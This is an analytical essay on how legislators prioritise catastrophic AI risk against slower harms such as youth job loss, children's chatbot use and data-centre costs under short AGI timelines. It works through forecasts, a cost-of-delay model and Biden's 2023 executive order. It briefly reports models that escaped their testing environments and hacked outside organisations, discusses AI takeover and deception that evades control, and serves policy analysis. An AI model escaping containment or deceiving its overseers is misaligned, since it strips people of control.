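# How policymakers prioritise catastrophic AI risk against slower social harms under short timelines

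## What policymakers are weighing, and what a short timeline means

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for several reasons, which compete for legislative time. Some officials and lawmakers expect AI to match or exceed people at most tasks within a few years, and fear it could then kill large numbers of people or escape human control. They also answer to voters who worry about their jobs, their children's use of chatbots, and how much electricity data centres consume, so they have to decide how much effort to give each problem.

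Suppose a legislature has six weeks of session left and four AI bills before it. One would make developers test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for dangerous abilities before release. Another would restrict chatbots that act as companions to children. A third would make employers give notice when they replace staff with AI, and a fourth would charge data centres, rather than households, for new power lines. Each bill needs a committee hearing, a floor vote and somebody to negotiate with the companies that oppose it. The legislature's leaders think they can pass two. The other two will wait a year, and how much that matters depends partly on what AI will be able to do by then.

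### Catastrophic risk and the slower harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable irreversible damage. This could happen through misuse, when somebody uses a model to build a weapon or attack computer networks, or through loss of control, when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. A small loss of control occurred in the summer of 2026. According to the host of an August interview for Lawfare, a legal publication, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked outside organisations, which their developers had not intended.

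Laws and studies use very different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, said 70%. But a bad industrial accident can kill 50 people, so these figures are little help in estimating the chance of an event that threatens a whole society.

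The slower harms, which build up over time, are job loss, harm to children and environmental damage from data centres. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let him cut his customer-support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. In August of that year the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had helped him plan his suicide. Most voters experience the cost of data centres through their electricity bills, and by September 2026 a measure to control how much AI adds to those bills was before Congress, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

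### What the forecasts refer to

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and a short timeline puts that within about five years. People usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. Forecasters define AGI differently, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare that the term is "deliberately vague". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual account of how AGI leads to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, with little human help, and progress speeds up.

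*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026), summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues changed their own forecasts sharply in response to the estimate.

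The forecasts cover two events. One is the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human research team working without AI. The other is the arrival of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and so could automate all white-collar work.

Paul Christiano also has a short timeline, but for an AI takeover rather than for a particular AI ability. He helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals of some kind run affairs on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against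 the US military. Days later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed test, which is to train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, sets its own four conditions for AGI, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the site's figures.

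The long timeline comes from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The paper defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

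| Forecaster | Date | Event | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About even odds within three years, if development runs at full speed | Wells |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if laboratories do not slow down | Patel |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
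| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | Two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

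Several of these estimates depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Christiano's odds and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but some legislators propose doing so. Christiano thinks the risk would stay very high even if governments slowed it. The expert panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Accounting for that 80% gives very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050.

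The AI Futures Project and the panel disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Their different definitions do not explain the gap between 2028 and 2050, and if anything should narrow it, because the earlier forecast uses the harder standard. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds, within about a year, to AI that beats the top experts at virtually everything, while the panel's AGI only has to beat nine in ten professionals.

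People who expected fast AI progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. The panel's median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A model from Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

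That is a reason to lower the long estimates somewhat, though 18 months of near-term forecasts are weak evidence about 2050. The shortest estimates rest partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check. Until this autumn Kokotajlo, the most bullish of his group, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the group's move to 2027 was METR's report, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

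A US Congress lasts two years, so a forecast date limits how many Congresses can legislate beforehand. If AI can replace a laboratory's researchers sometime in 2027, the Congress that convenes in January 2027 is the only new one that can act before then, and it may have only months. Hassabis's dates might leave time for one more Congress, and the panel's median leaves time for about a dozen.

Under a short timeline, the "slower harms" may also not be slower. If AI becomes able to do all white-collar work before 2028, mass layoffs could arrive in the same few years as the catastrophic risks. But employers may take much longer than that to adopt AI, and people who agree about what it will be able to do still disagree about how quickly employers will use it.

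### What is scarce

The most obvious constraint is floor time, the hours in which a chamber can debate and vote. *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026) reports that both houses came back for a brief session in September 2026, then left to campaign until mid-November. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana hoped to pass his bill for a company-controlled "kill switch" by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block by objecting. He chose it because he thought passing an ordinary AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, and probably in the "lame duck" weeks after them too, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). According to News From The States, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was the one on electricity costs, which the outlet called "relatively toothless".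 A short session favours the measures that draw the fewest objections, which may have little to do with how serious the harms are.

Enforcing a law takes expert staff and money. A rule that developers must test their models does little if the regulator employs nobody who can read the results. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that national institutions would need far more money and talent than almost any current plan gave them. They doubted that governments could build the expertise quickly, so they wanted developers to have to prove their systems safe. Rules on children's chatbots and on data centres also need inspectors, but a regulator can probably hire people to check age limits or meter readings more easily than people who can judge whether a model could help make a pathogen.

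Political capital is the goodwill and leverage that a leader uses up in getting colleagues to do what they would rather not. Those colleagues may resist an AI proposal for reasons unrelated to AI. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January 2027, had declined to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. To create the panel, Jeffries would have to overrule people whose votes he needs on other matters.

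Congress also has few concessions to offer AI companies in a deal. The companies would like preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress grants preemption in return for protections for children, it cannot offer it again the following year in return for tests of frontier models, and it has little else that the companies want as much.

Some of these limits can be eased. A legislature can vote for more money and a regulator can raise salaries, even if recruitment takes a year or two. Public attention can also grow. Lau and colleagues note that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, although the question combined the two, so the result cannot show which harm voters had in mind. State legislatures add floor time, unless preemption cancels what they pass.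 A session that is about to close is much harder to extend. Leaders can put off a recess, which some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to do in September, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But when a Congress ends in January, every bill it has not passed dies and sponsors have to start again. Crowding out, where attention or resources for one risk reduce what another receives, is therefore a more serious worry in the last weeks of a session than in a budget round.

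### Four positions

People who put catastrophe first would use the limited time to prevent losses that nobody can repair afterwards. Those who put present harms first would use it to reduce damage that people already suffer. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) took that side on the premise that AI was nowhere near doing AI research, which METR's findings have since made out of date. A third group wants to address both together because the two kinds of risk often share causes and remedies. As Bengio and colleagues put it, "This is not a question of either/or." A fourth group puts growth first and wants little regulation, and President Donald Trump has been closest to this position. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how he called safety warnings a "hoax" that September, then signed a voluntary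 accord with AI executives later in the month.

Real rankings are messier than these four. Kokotajlo puts catastrophe first, and his list of the problems with building superintelligence starts with loss of control, concentration of power and a third world war. But he told Lawfare that jobs come fourth, ahead of terrorists with bioweapons.

Officials in Washington, London, Brussels and Sacramento have all had to choose whether to prioritise catastrophic AI risk or slower social harms. Some of them did not expect powerful AI soon, and including them helps show whether timelines affect that choice. If a minister who thinks AGI is decades away and a senator who expects it in three years both prioritise testing frontier models over addressing layoffs, timelines probably don't explain their choice. If they choose differently, timelines are one possible explanation, along with differences in party,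 voters and lobbying.

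## How a short deadline changes the weighing

People who would put catastrophe first give four reasons: the size of the loss, its permanence, a closing window for action, and neglect.

An AI catastrophe could do far more harm than layoffs or electricity bills do in a year. Even a 1% chance of an event that would kill ten million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Existential risks are the extreme case. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines them as risks that could end in human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.

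Permanence matters because legislatures mostly learn from their mistakes. They pass a weak unemployment law, see it fail and amend it. Similarly, a regulator that let data centres push costs onto households can order refunds. But a catastrophe that destroyed these institutions would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Some slower harms are also permanent for the people who suffer them. A later law might protect other children, but it can't bring back Adam Raine.

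A law on dangerous AI only helps if it takes effect before the damage, so there is a deadline for passing it. Some people add that the slower harms can wait, since a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help repair them. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write about the long-term future, think this makes sense for many problems, though they warn that work on some has to start well in advance. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, is unconvinced. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), asks what happens if AI-designed fusion power comes too late, or does not address the water that AI uses.

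Neglect is a reason to prioritise a problem because an extra hour of a committee's time achieves more where there has been little attention. Laid-off workers, parents and people with high electricity bills can lobby for themselves, but the victims of a future catastrophe do not know who they are. Markets also handle very rare disasters badly. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump White House's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that government is better placed to deal with such risks than insurance or lawsuits are. Loi and colleagues think worries about the far future already receive outsized resources, and cite the $336 million that one funder, Open Philanthropy, has put into AI safety research. That money pays for research rather than for laws or inspectors, so a legislature may still have neglected the problem.

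Policymakers can delay action on even an enormous risk for a year with little harm if nothing dangerous can happen in that year. The size of a risk therefore doesn't settle which bill should pass this month.

### The cost of waiting a year

The cost of delay is the extra expected harm from passing a measure one year later. For a bill on the safety of frontier models, it is four numbers multiplied together:

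> cost of delay = (chance that AI reaches the danger point that year) × (chance of catastrophe if it does) × (share of that risk the bill removes) × (loss)

The danger point is the stage at which AI becomes able to cause the catastrophe. The calculation includes only one year's chance, because a bill that passes next year still covers the years after that.

When policymakers delay action on a slower harm by a year, the loss is the harm done that year that they could have prevented and that nobody can later repair. This excludes layoffs that would have happened under any law, and lost wages that a government could later reimburse.

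Suppose a legislature has time to pass one more bill and must choose between one on frontier safety and one on jobs. All the numbers are invented. If AI reaches the danger point, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and a catastrophe would cause 1,000,000 units of harm. The safety bill would remove 10% of that risk, so it would prevent an expected 5,000 units of harm if AI reaches the danger point. The legislature then multiplies those 5,000 units by the chance that AI reaches that point this year. Delaying the jobs bill causes 1,000 units of harm a year, so the two bills are equally urgent when that chance is 20%.

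| Chance of reaching the danger point this year | Cost of delaying the safety bill | Which goes first if delaying the jobs bill costs 1,000 | Which goes first if it costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | Jobs | Jobs |
| 20% | 1,000 | Equal | Jobs |
| 30% | 1,500 | Safety | Jobs |
| 40% | 2,000 | Safety | Equal |
| 50% | 2,500 | Safety | Safety |

Two officials can therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and how well the safety bill would work, but disagree about which bill should come first. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, or about 1.5% a year if the chance is the same every year. If AGI were the danger point, delaying the safety bill by a year would lose about 75 units, and the jobs bill would clearly come first. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive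 before 2028. If that were the danger point, the same delay would lose between 1,750 and 3,250 units.

But AI that could do all white-collar work by 2028 would probably also make delaying the jobs bill more harmful. The last column of the table shows the result if that harm doubles, to 2,000 units. The jobs bill then goes first at a 30% yearly chance, and the break-even point rises to 40%, which is inside the AI Futures Project's range. A shorter timeline makes both bills more urgent, and which should go first depends on how quickly the harm from delaying each one grows.

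The calculation also assumes that a bill works as soon as it passes. Most do not, because regulators have to write rules and hire people. If the safety bill takes three years to take effect, passing it now rather than next year makes no difference until the fourth year. Suppose the chance of reaching the danger point is 40% this year, 40% next year and 5% in the fourth year. Delaying a bill that worked at once would lose 2,000 units, while delaying the slow one would lose 250. The slow bill is worthless if the danger is certain to arrive within two years.

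That objection is sound, but it counts against slow laws rather than against putting catastrophe first. Officials who expect danger within two years should prefer measures that work in weeks, such as making developers report dangerous test results. A licensing system that takes years to build suits officials who expect the danger in five or ten years. The objection is also weaker if the risk continues for years after AI becomes dangerous, since a late law would still reduce it.

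### Very large losses and guessed probabilities

If the loss in the example is 100 times larger, the break-even chance falls from 20% to 0.2%. Even someone with the expert panel's long timeline would then pass the safety bill first. If the loss is 10,000 times larger, the break-even chance is 0.002%, and the size of the loss outweighs the other terms so heavily that timelines hardly matter.

Loi and colleagues think longtermism, the view that far-future effects should dominate people's decisions now, makes this mistake. They argue that even a 1% chance, multiplied by the interests of a nearly infinite number of future people, outweighs every present concern, including respect for human rights. They would not let benefits elsewhere simply outweigh basic rights. The Brussels think tank CEPS objects that longtermists in effect set the discount rate for future benefits at zero (*The longtermist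 fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, 2024). Governments usually count a euro of future benefit as worth less than a euro today, partly because the future benefit may never arrive.

These are good objections to longtermism, but the case for acting on a short timeline does not depend on counting future generations. If the catastrophe might come in three years, a discount rate of 3% a year reduces the loss by less than a tenth. If it would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive now, and the yearly chance of reaching the danger point is 10%, then under the example's other assumptions a year's delay would lead to four million expected deaths. CEPS placed the threat from superintelligence in "the very far future", which anybody with a short timeline would dispute.

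Another of CEPS's arguments still applies if the timeline is short. Climate change, a new pandemic or a war that disinformation helped to start could also threaten humanity, and AI might help prevent them. A bill that slows AI down could therefore risk enormous losses as well as prevent them, so policymakers could no longer judge it by the size of the possible loss alone. The argument is stronger against a pause on AI development than against a requirement to test models before release, which would delay AI's benefits much less.

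A legislature can spend part of its session on slower harms even if a catastrophe would cause a huge loss. The first law on frontier testing might remove 10% of the risk and the fifth almost none, so a jobs bill can reasonably come after the first rather than after all five. Someone who treats the loss as infinite cannot reason this way, because any share of infinity is still infinite. That seems a good reason to give the loss a finite value.

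The finite numbers are guesses, though. Loi and colleagues call this false precision. Estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 come from expert opinion rather than repeated trials, as with a coin toss. The errors also multiply. At a 20% yearly chance, the expected loss from delaying the safety bill is 1,000 units. If each of the three probabilities behind that figure could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 37 to 27,000 units.

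A legislature that passes the jobs bill because the safety bill's numbers are too uncertain is still betting that delaying the safety bill does less harm, and its estimate for jobs is also a guess. The formula is most useful for finding out what people disagree about. If two committee members differ because one thinks the safety bill would remove 10% of the risk and the other thinks 1%, they should discuss redrafting the bill rather than argue about AGI.

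Loi and colleagues also object that people who talk about AGI treat its arrival as fixed, when governments could choose to promote or prevent it. Anybody who uses the formula can make the same mistake by treating the yearly chance of reaching the danger point as fixed. That chance depends partly on policy, and a law that slowed development would reduce it. Their alternative starts from rights and evidence of harm. It includes assessing how particular AI systems affect fundamental rights and investigating data centres and discrimination. They also want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", but do not say how a legislature with one slot should divide its time between those guardrails and the assessments and investigations.

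### How quickly AI is taking jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite his forecast as one reason to look for early signs of job loss. They looked for these signs in the records of ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

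In new figures published in August 2026, the same economists found no economy-wide job losses associated with AI (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while it grew by about 10% among people of the same age in less exposed work. Employment in the exposed group was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers seem to have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more.

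Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused all of this. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.

Other researchers have found less. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several of their studies. Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of chatbot use to Danish government records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Iscenko and Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the OECD's conclusion that the part language models play in young people's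 difficulties "appears to be limited".

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in June, July and August 2026, when the newest graduates were looking for work, compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The results were the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not started.

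These results are compatible because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data and still widens the gap in the payroll study. White-collar employment as a whole has also fallen. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculated in November that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The number of these jobs had dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

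Job loss has been slow across the economy but quicker for people trying to start office careers. Fairlie and Wu note that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now. Amodei could still be right, because his five years run until 2030 and a much more capable model could quickly change employers' behaviour. But the data don't yet justify doubling the jobs figure in the example.

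A jobs bill that makes employers give notice before replacing staff does nothing for people who were never hired. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Molly Kinder, a researcher who was leaving the Brookings Institution, suggested measures that come closer to addressing this problem. She would make companies that cut young workers pay into a fund for white-collar apprenticeships, and would give older workers wage insurance. Kinder expects a "messy middle", possibly lasting decades, rather than a sudden collapse in employment. Most jobs would survive but some of the best-paid ones would disappear, and she thinks even that would be politically explosive. Delay also does more lasting damage than the total number of jobs suggests, because a government can replace a year's wages more easily than the first years of a career.

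### Slow harms that end in catastrophe

The choice between the two bills looks different if unemployment can itself lead to catastrophe. Loi and colleagues suspect that people who calculate existential risk favour short causal chains because short chains are easier to model, though they admit that showing this bias would take more research. A longer chain might run from human rights violations to weaker democracies, then to governments that cannot cooperate, and finally to a failure to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues think this route to collapse is about as plausible as one through AI that pursues the wrong goals.

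Kasirzadeh develops the idea in most detail. She calls the usual picture of a superintelligence causing one abrupt disaster "decisive" risk. In "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until something sets off a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her 2040 scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and political resistance to the necessary taxes has kept governments from paying an adequate basic income. Fake images and propaganda have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars because governments are too weak and too distrusted to cooperate.

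She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that nobody could predict how so many small harms will interact. She thinks that is a reason to watch for warning signs, with separate bodies monitoring different sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants central controls on decisive risk, like those on nuclear weapons.

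Her scenario does not clearly favour the jobs bill. The collapse starts with a cyberattack, which a frontier-safety law might prevent. The scenario also builds up gradually to 2040, and people with short timelines do not think that much time is left, although very fast AI could shorten the build-up.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could eventually lose influence over what happens to them, and even the ability to afford land and energy, without a sudden event or an AI system that seeks power. It holds that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human work. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose out to companies that do not. Wages shrink, and people have less to spend. A state that lives mainly on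 taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the change.

If that is right, the jobs bill also becomes harder to pass the longer it is delayed. Workers can win protections partly because employers need their labour, so each year that employers need it less makes the next law harder to pass. In the example, suppose that delaying the jobs bill by a year raised the chance of a 1,000,000-unit collapse by 0.1 percentage points. That would add 1,000 units to the harm from delay, doubling it.

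But nobody has evidence for such a number, and anybody who can link a favourite cause to the end of civilisation can produce one like it. An ordinary jobs bill would also probably not reduce the risk much. Welfare payments would keep people fed without giving them back their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from capable AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the work would have to come after AI is in wide use, in managing how society absorbs it and making sure people's needs are met.

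Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe a society sliding towards disaster through feedback loops that only make matters worse, whereas real people resist by organising, striking and voting. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that people may notice the change and still fail to stop it, because companies and governments under competitive pressure will push the other way. But resistance has started early. Casey Newton, who interviewed Kinder for Platformer, mentioned graduates booing commencement speakers who brought up AI. Jedlička is not entirely reassured by such resistance, since he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of powerful AI could be as disruptive as the AI itself.

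### Attempts to reconcile the camps

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two sides well before timelines became this short. Baum called them "presentists", who want attention on existing AI, and "futurists", who want it on AI that could transform society. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also described two seemingly separate communities, and both papers proposed ways to bring the sides together. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who discuss these proposals in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), thought the labels caused some of the division. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, people who say "long-term" may mean a date, a level of AI ability, a moral view about what matters, or a factual belief about what is likely, so two people can agree on one of these and disagree on the rest.

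Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 is worried about the near term, and may not care at all about generations in the far future.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, in which people support the same measure without resolving their different reasons for it. Sætra and Danaher (2023) argued that people should assess each risk separately from the politics of risk, so that factional quarrels do not leave both kinds of harm unmanaged.

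Ball gave Wiblin an example of a measure that might attract such agreement. He thinks the technical fixes that would help prevent another case like Adam Raine's are similar to those that would stop a model from helping someone build a bioweapon, because in both cases the developer has to notice dangerous use and respond to it. A parent and a biosecurity expert could therefore support the same monitoring rule. This overlap helps when one bill can serve both purposes, but not when a leader has to choose between testing frontier models and deciding who pays for power lines.

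### The case for waiting

Ball also makes the best-known argument for doing less, although he told Wiblin there was an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. He thinks government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding after citizens notice a problem. He also thinks policy needs more certainty than a private bet, because a policy imposes one person's forecast on millions of others.

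His main worry is that early rules are hard to undo. A legislature might write a law about AI that escapes control when the real problem turns out to be a few companies with too much power. It might restrict models that anybody can download, and only later discover that those models had kept the large companies in check. Or it might set up a regulator that professions capture to protect their own jobs. He expects industries from therapy to screenwriting to try this, so he is wary of many of the laws that people worried about unemployment would like.

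An obvious objection is that a catastrophe could leave no one able to react to it. Ball partly accepts this and makes exceptions for biosecurity and cybersecurity, where the threats are well understood and specific technical defences exist. He also makes exceptions for transparency rules and whistleblower protections, which he thinks would help in almost any future. But he does not expect a sudden takeover, because putting AI into factories, weapons and power grids takes decades of investment.

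Suppose, in the same example, that a year of study would produce a better safety bill, one that removes 15% of the risk instead of 10%, and that whichever version passes can never be changed. If the chance of reaching the danger point is 20% this year and 60% in later years, waiting loses 1,000 units this year and gains 1,500 afterwards, so the legislature should wait. If the chance is 50% this year and 30% later, waiting loses 2,500 and gains only 750. Ball's argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for somebody who shares his 20-year horizon than for somebody who expects the danger next year. Even when waiting looks better, a legislature could pass the weaker bill now with a two-year expiry date, which would force it to reconsider the law once it knew more.

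## The Biden White House, 2023–2025: national security and jobs

Ben Buchanan was President Joe Biden's special adviser on AI. In March 2025, about six weeks after Biden left office, Buchanan told the journalist Ezra Klein that he expected something like AGI within a few years. Over the previous two years, the administration had made its AI policy mostly without new laws from Congress, so its record shows how officials with a short timeline used the powers they already had.

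Buchanan's 2025 forecast does not prove what he or Biden expected in 2023. The documents Biden signed at the time are better evidence of the administration's priorities.

### What Buchanan told Klein

Klein opened *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show, by reporting that people in AI laboratories and former White House officials expected AGI in "just a couple of years". *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an Understanding AI newsletter article about the interview, reports Buchanan's slightly later and vaguer forecast of transformative AI before the end of the decade.

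Much of his case concerned national security. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him as expecting AGI to bring "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities", and as calling it fundamental to American security that the country keep its lead. He also worried that people at San Francisco house parties guarded AI secrets too loosely. He defended safety rules by pointing to the early railways, which he thought had benefited from such rules.

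A forum post, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, reproduces the exchange in which Klein pressed Buchanan hardest. Klein complained that officials expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history in two or three years but had little to propose. "Everything is voluntary," he said, and the government had asked companies only to share safety data. Buchanan answered that officials need to understand a measure before they take it. He called this "intellectual humility", and saw no contradiction in expecting the technology soon without having a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He made an exception for chip export controls, which he thought would provide more time and were a good idea in almost any future. The administration had also set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, so that the next administration would have something to work with.

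Marcus first took Buchanan's remark about humility as doubt about the timeline, but Klein wrote to him that Buchanan probably meant doubt about what to do. Marcus saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years, which looks overconfident compared with the AI Futures Project's current forecasts.

Buchanan's answer resembles Dean Ball's case for waiting, but unlike Ball's, it has the weakness of relying on successors. Buchanan expected the technology to arrive under the next administration, so the groundwork he laid would help only if that administration chose to build on it.

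Klein also spent about 12 minutes on jobs, roughly half as long as on China. The administration's documents are the clearest record of what it did about jobs.

### The 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. The order set deadlines for tasks on both catastrophic risk and job loss, but the two sets of tasks bound different parties.

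To address catastrophic risk, Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Until officials set a better threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the order, dangerous models included those that could help with biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception.

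Companies had to hand over this information, so Klein was not quite right that everything was voluntary. But they could still release a model whatever the results, and until the government published testing guidance, they had to report only the tests they had chosen to run.

The section on workers put no comparable duty on employers. The president's economists had to write a report on AI and the labour market. The Labor Department had to assess whether existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance, could support people displaced by AI, and to list options for new laws. It also had to publish principles for employers, which other agencies would then consider encouraging. Finally, it had to remind employers who monitor staff with AI of their existing legal duty to pay for all hours worked.

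The civil-rights and consumer sections also mostly call for guidance. Biden only "encouraged" independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to use their powers.

The table lists the main tasks and their status at the end of October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) and Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024).

| Subject | Task | Deadline | Force | Position in October 2024 |
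|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Developers report training plans, security and test results | 90 days | Binding on companies | Companies reporting; rule for quarterly reports only proposed |
| Safety | Guidance on testing and managing dangerous models | 270 days | Guidance | Frameworks published |
| Workers | Economists' report on the labour market | 180 days | Report | Finished |
| Workers | Report on support for displaced workers | 180 days | Report | Finished, according to the White House |
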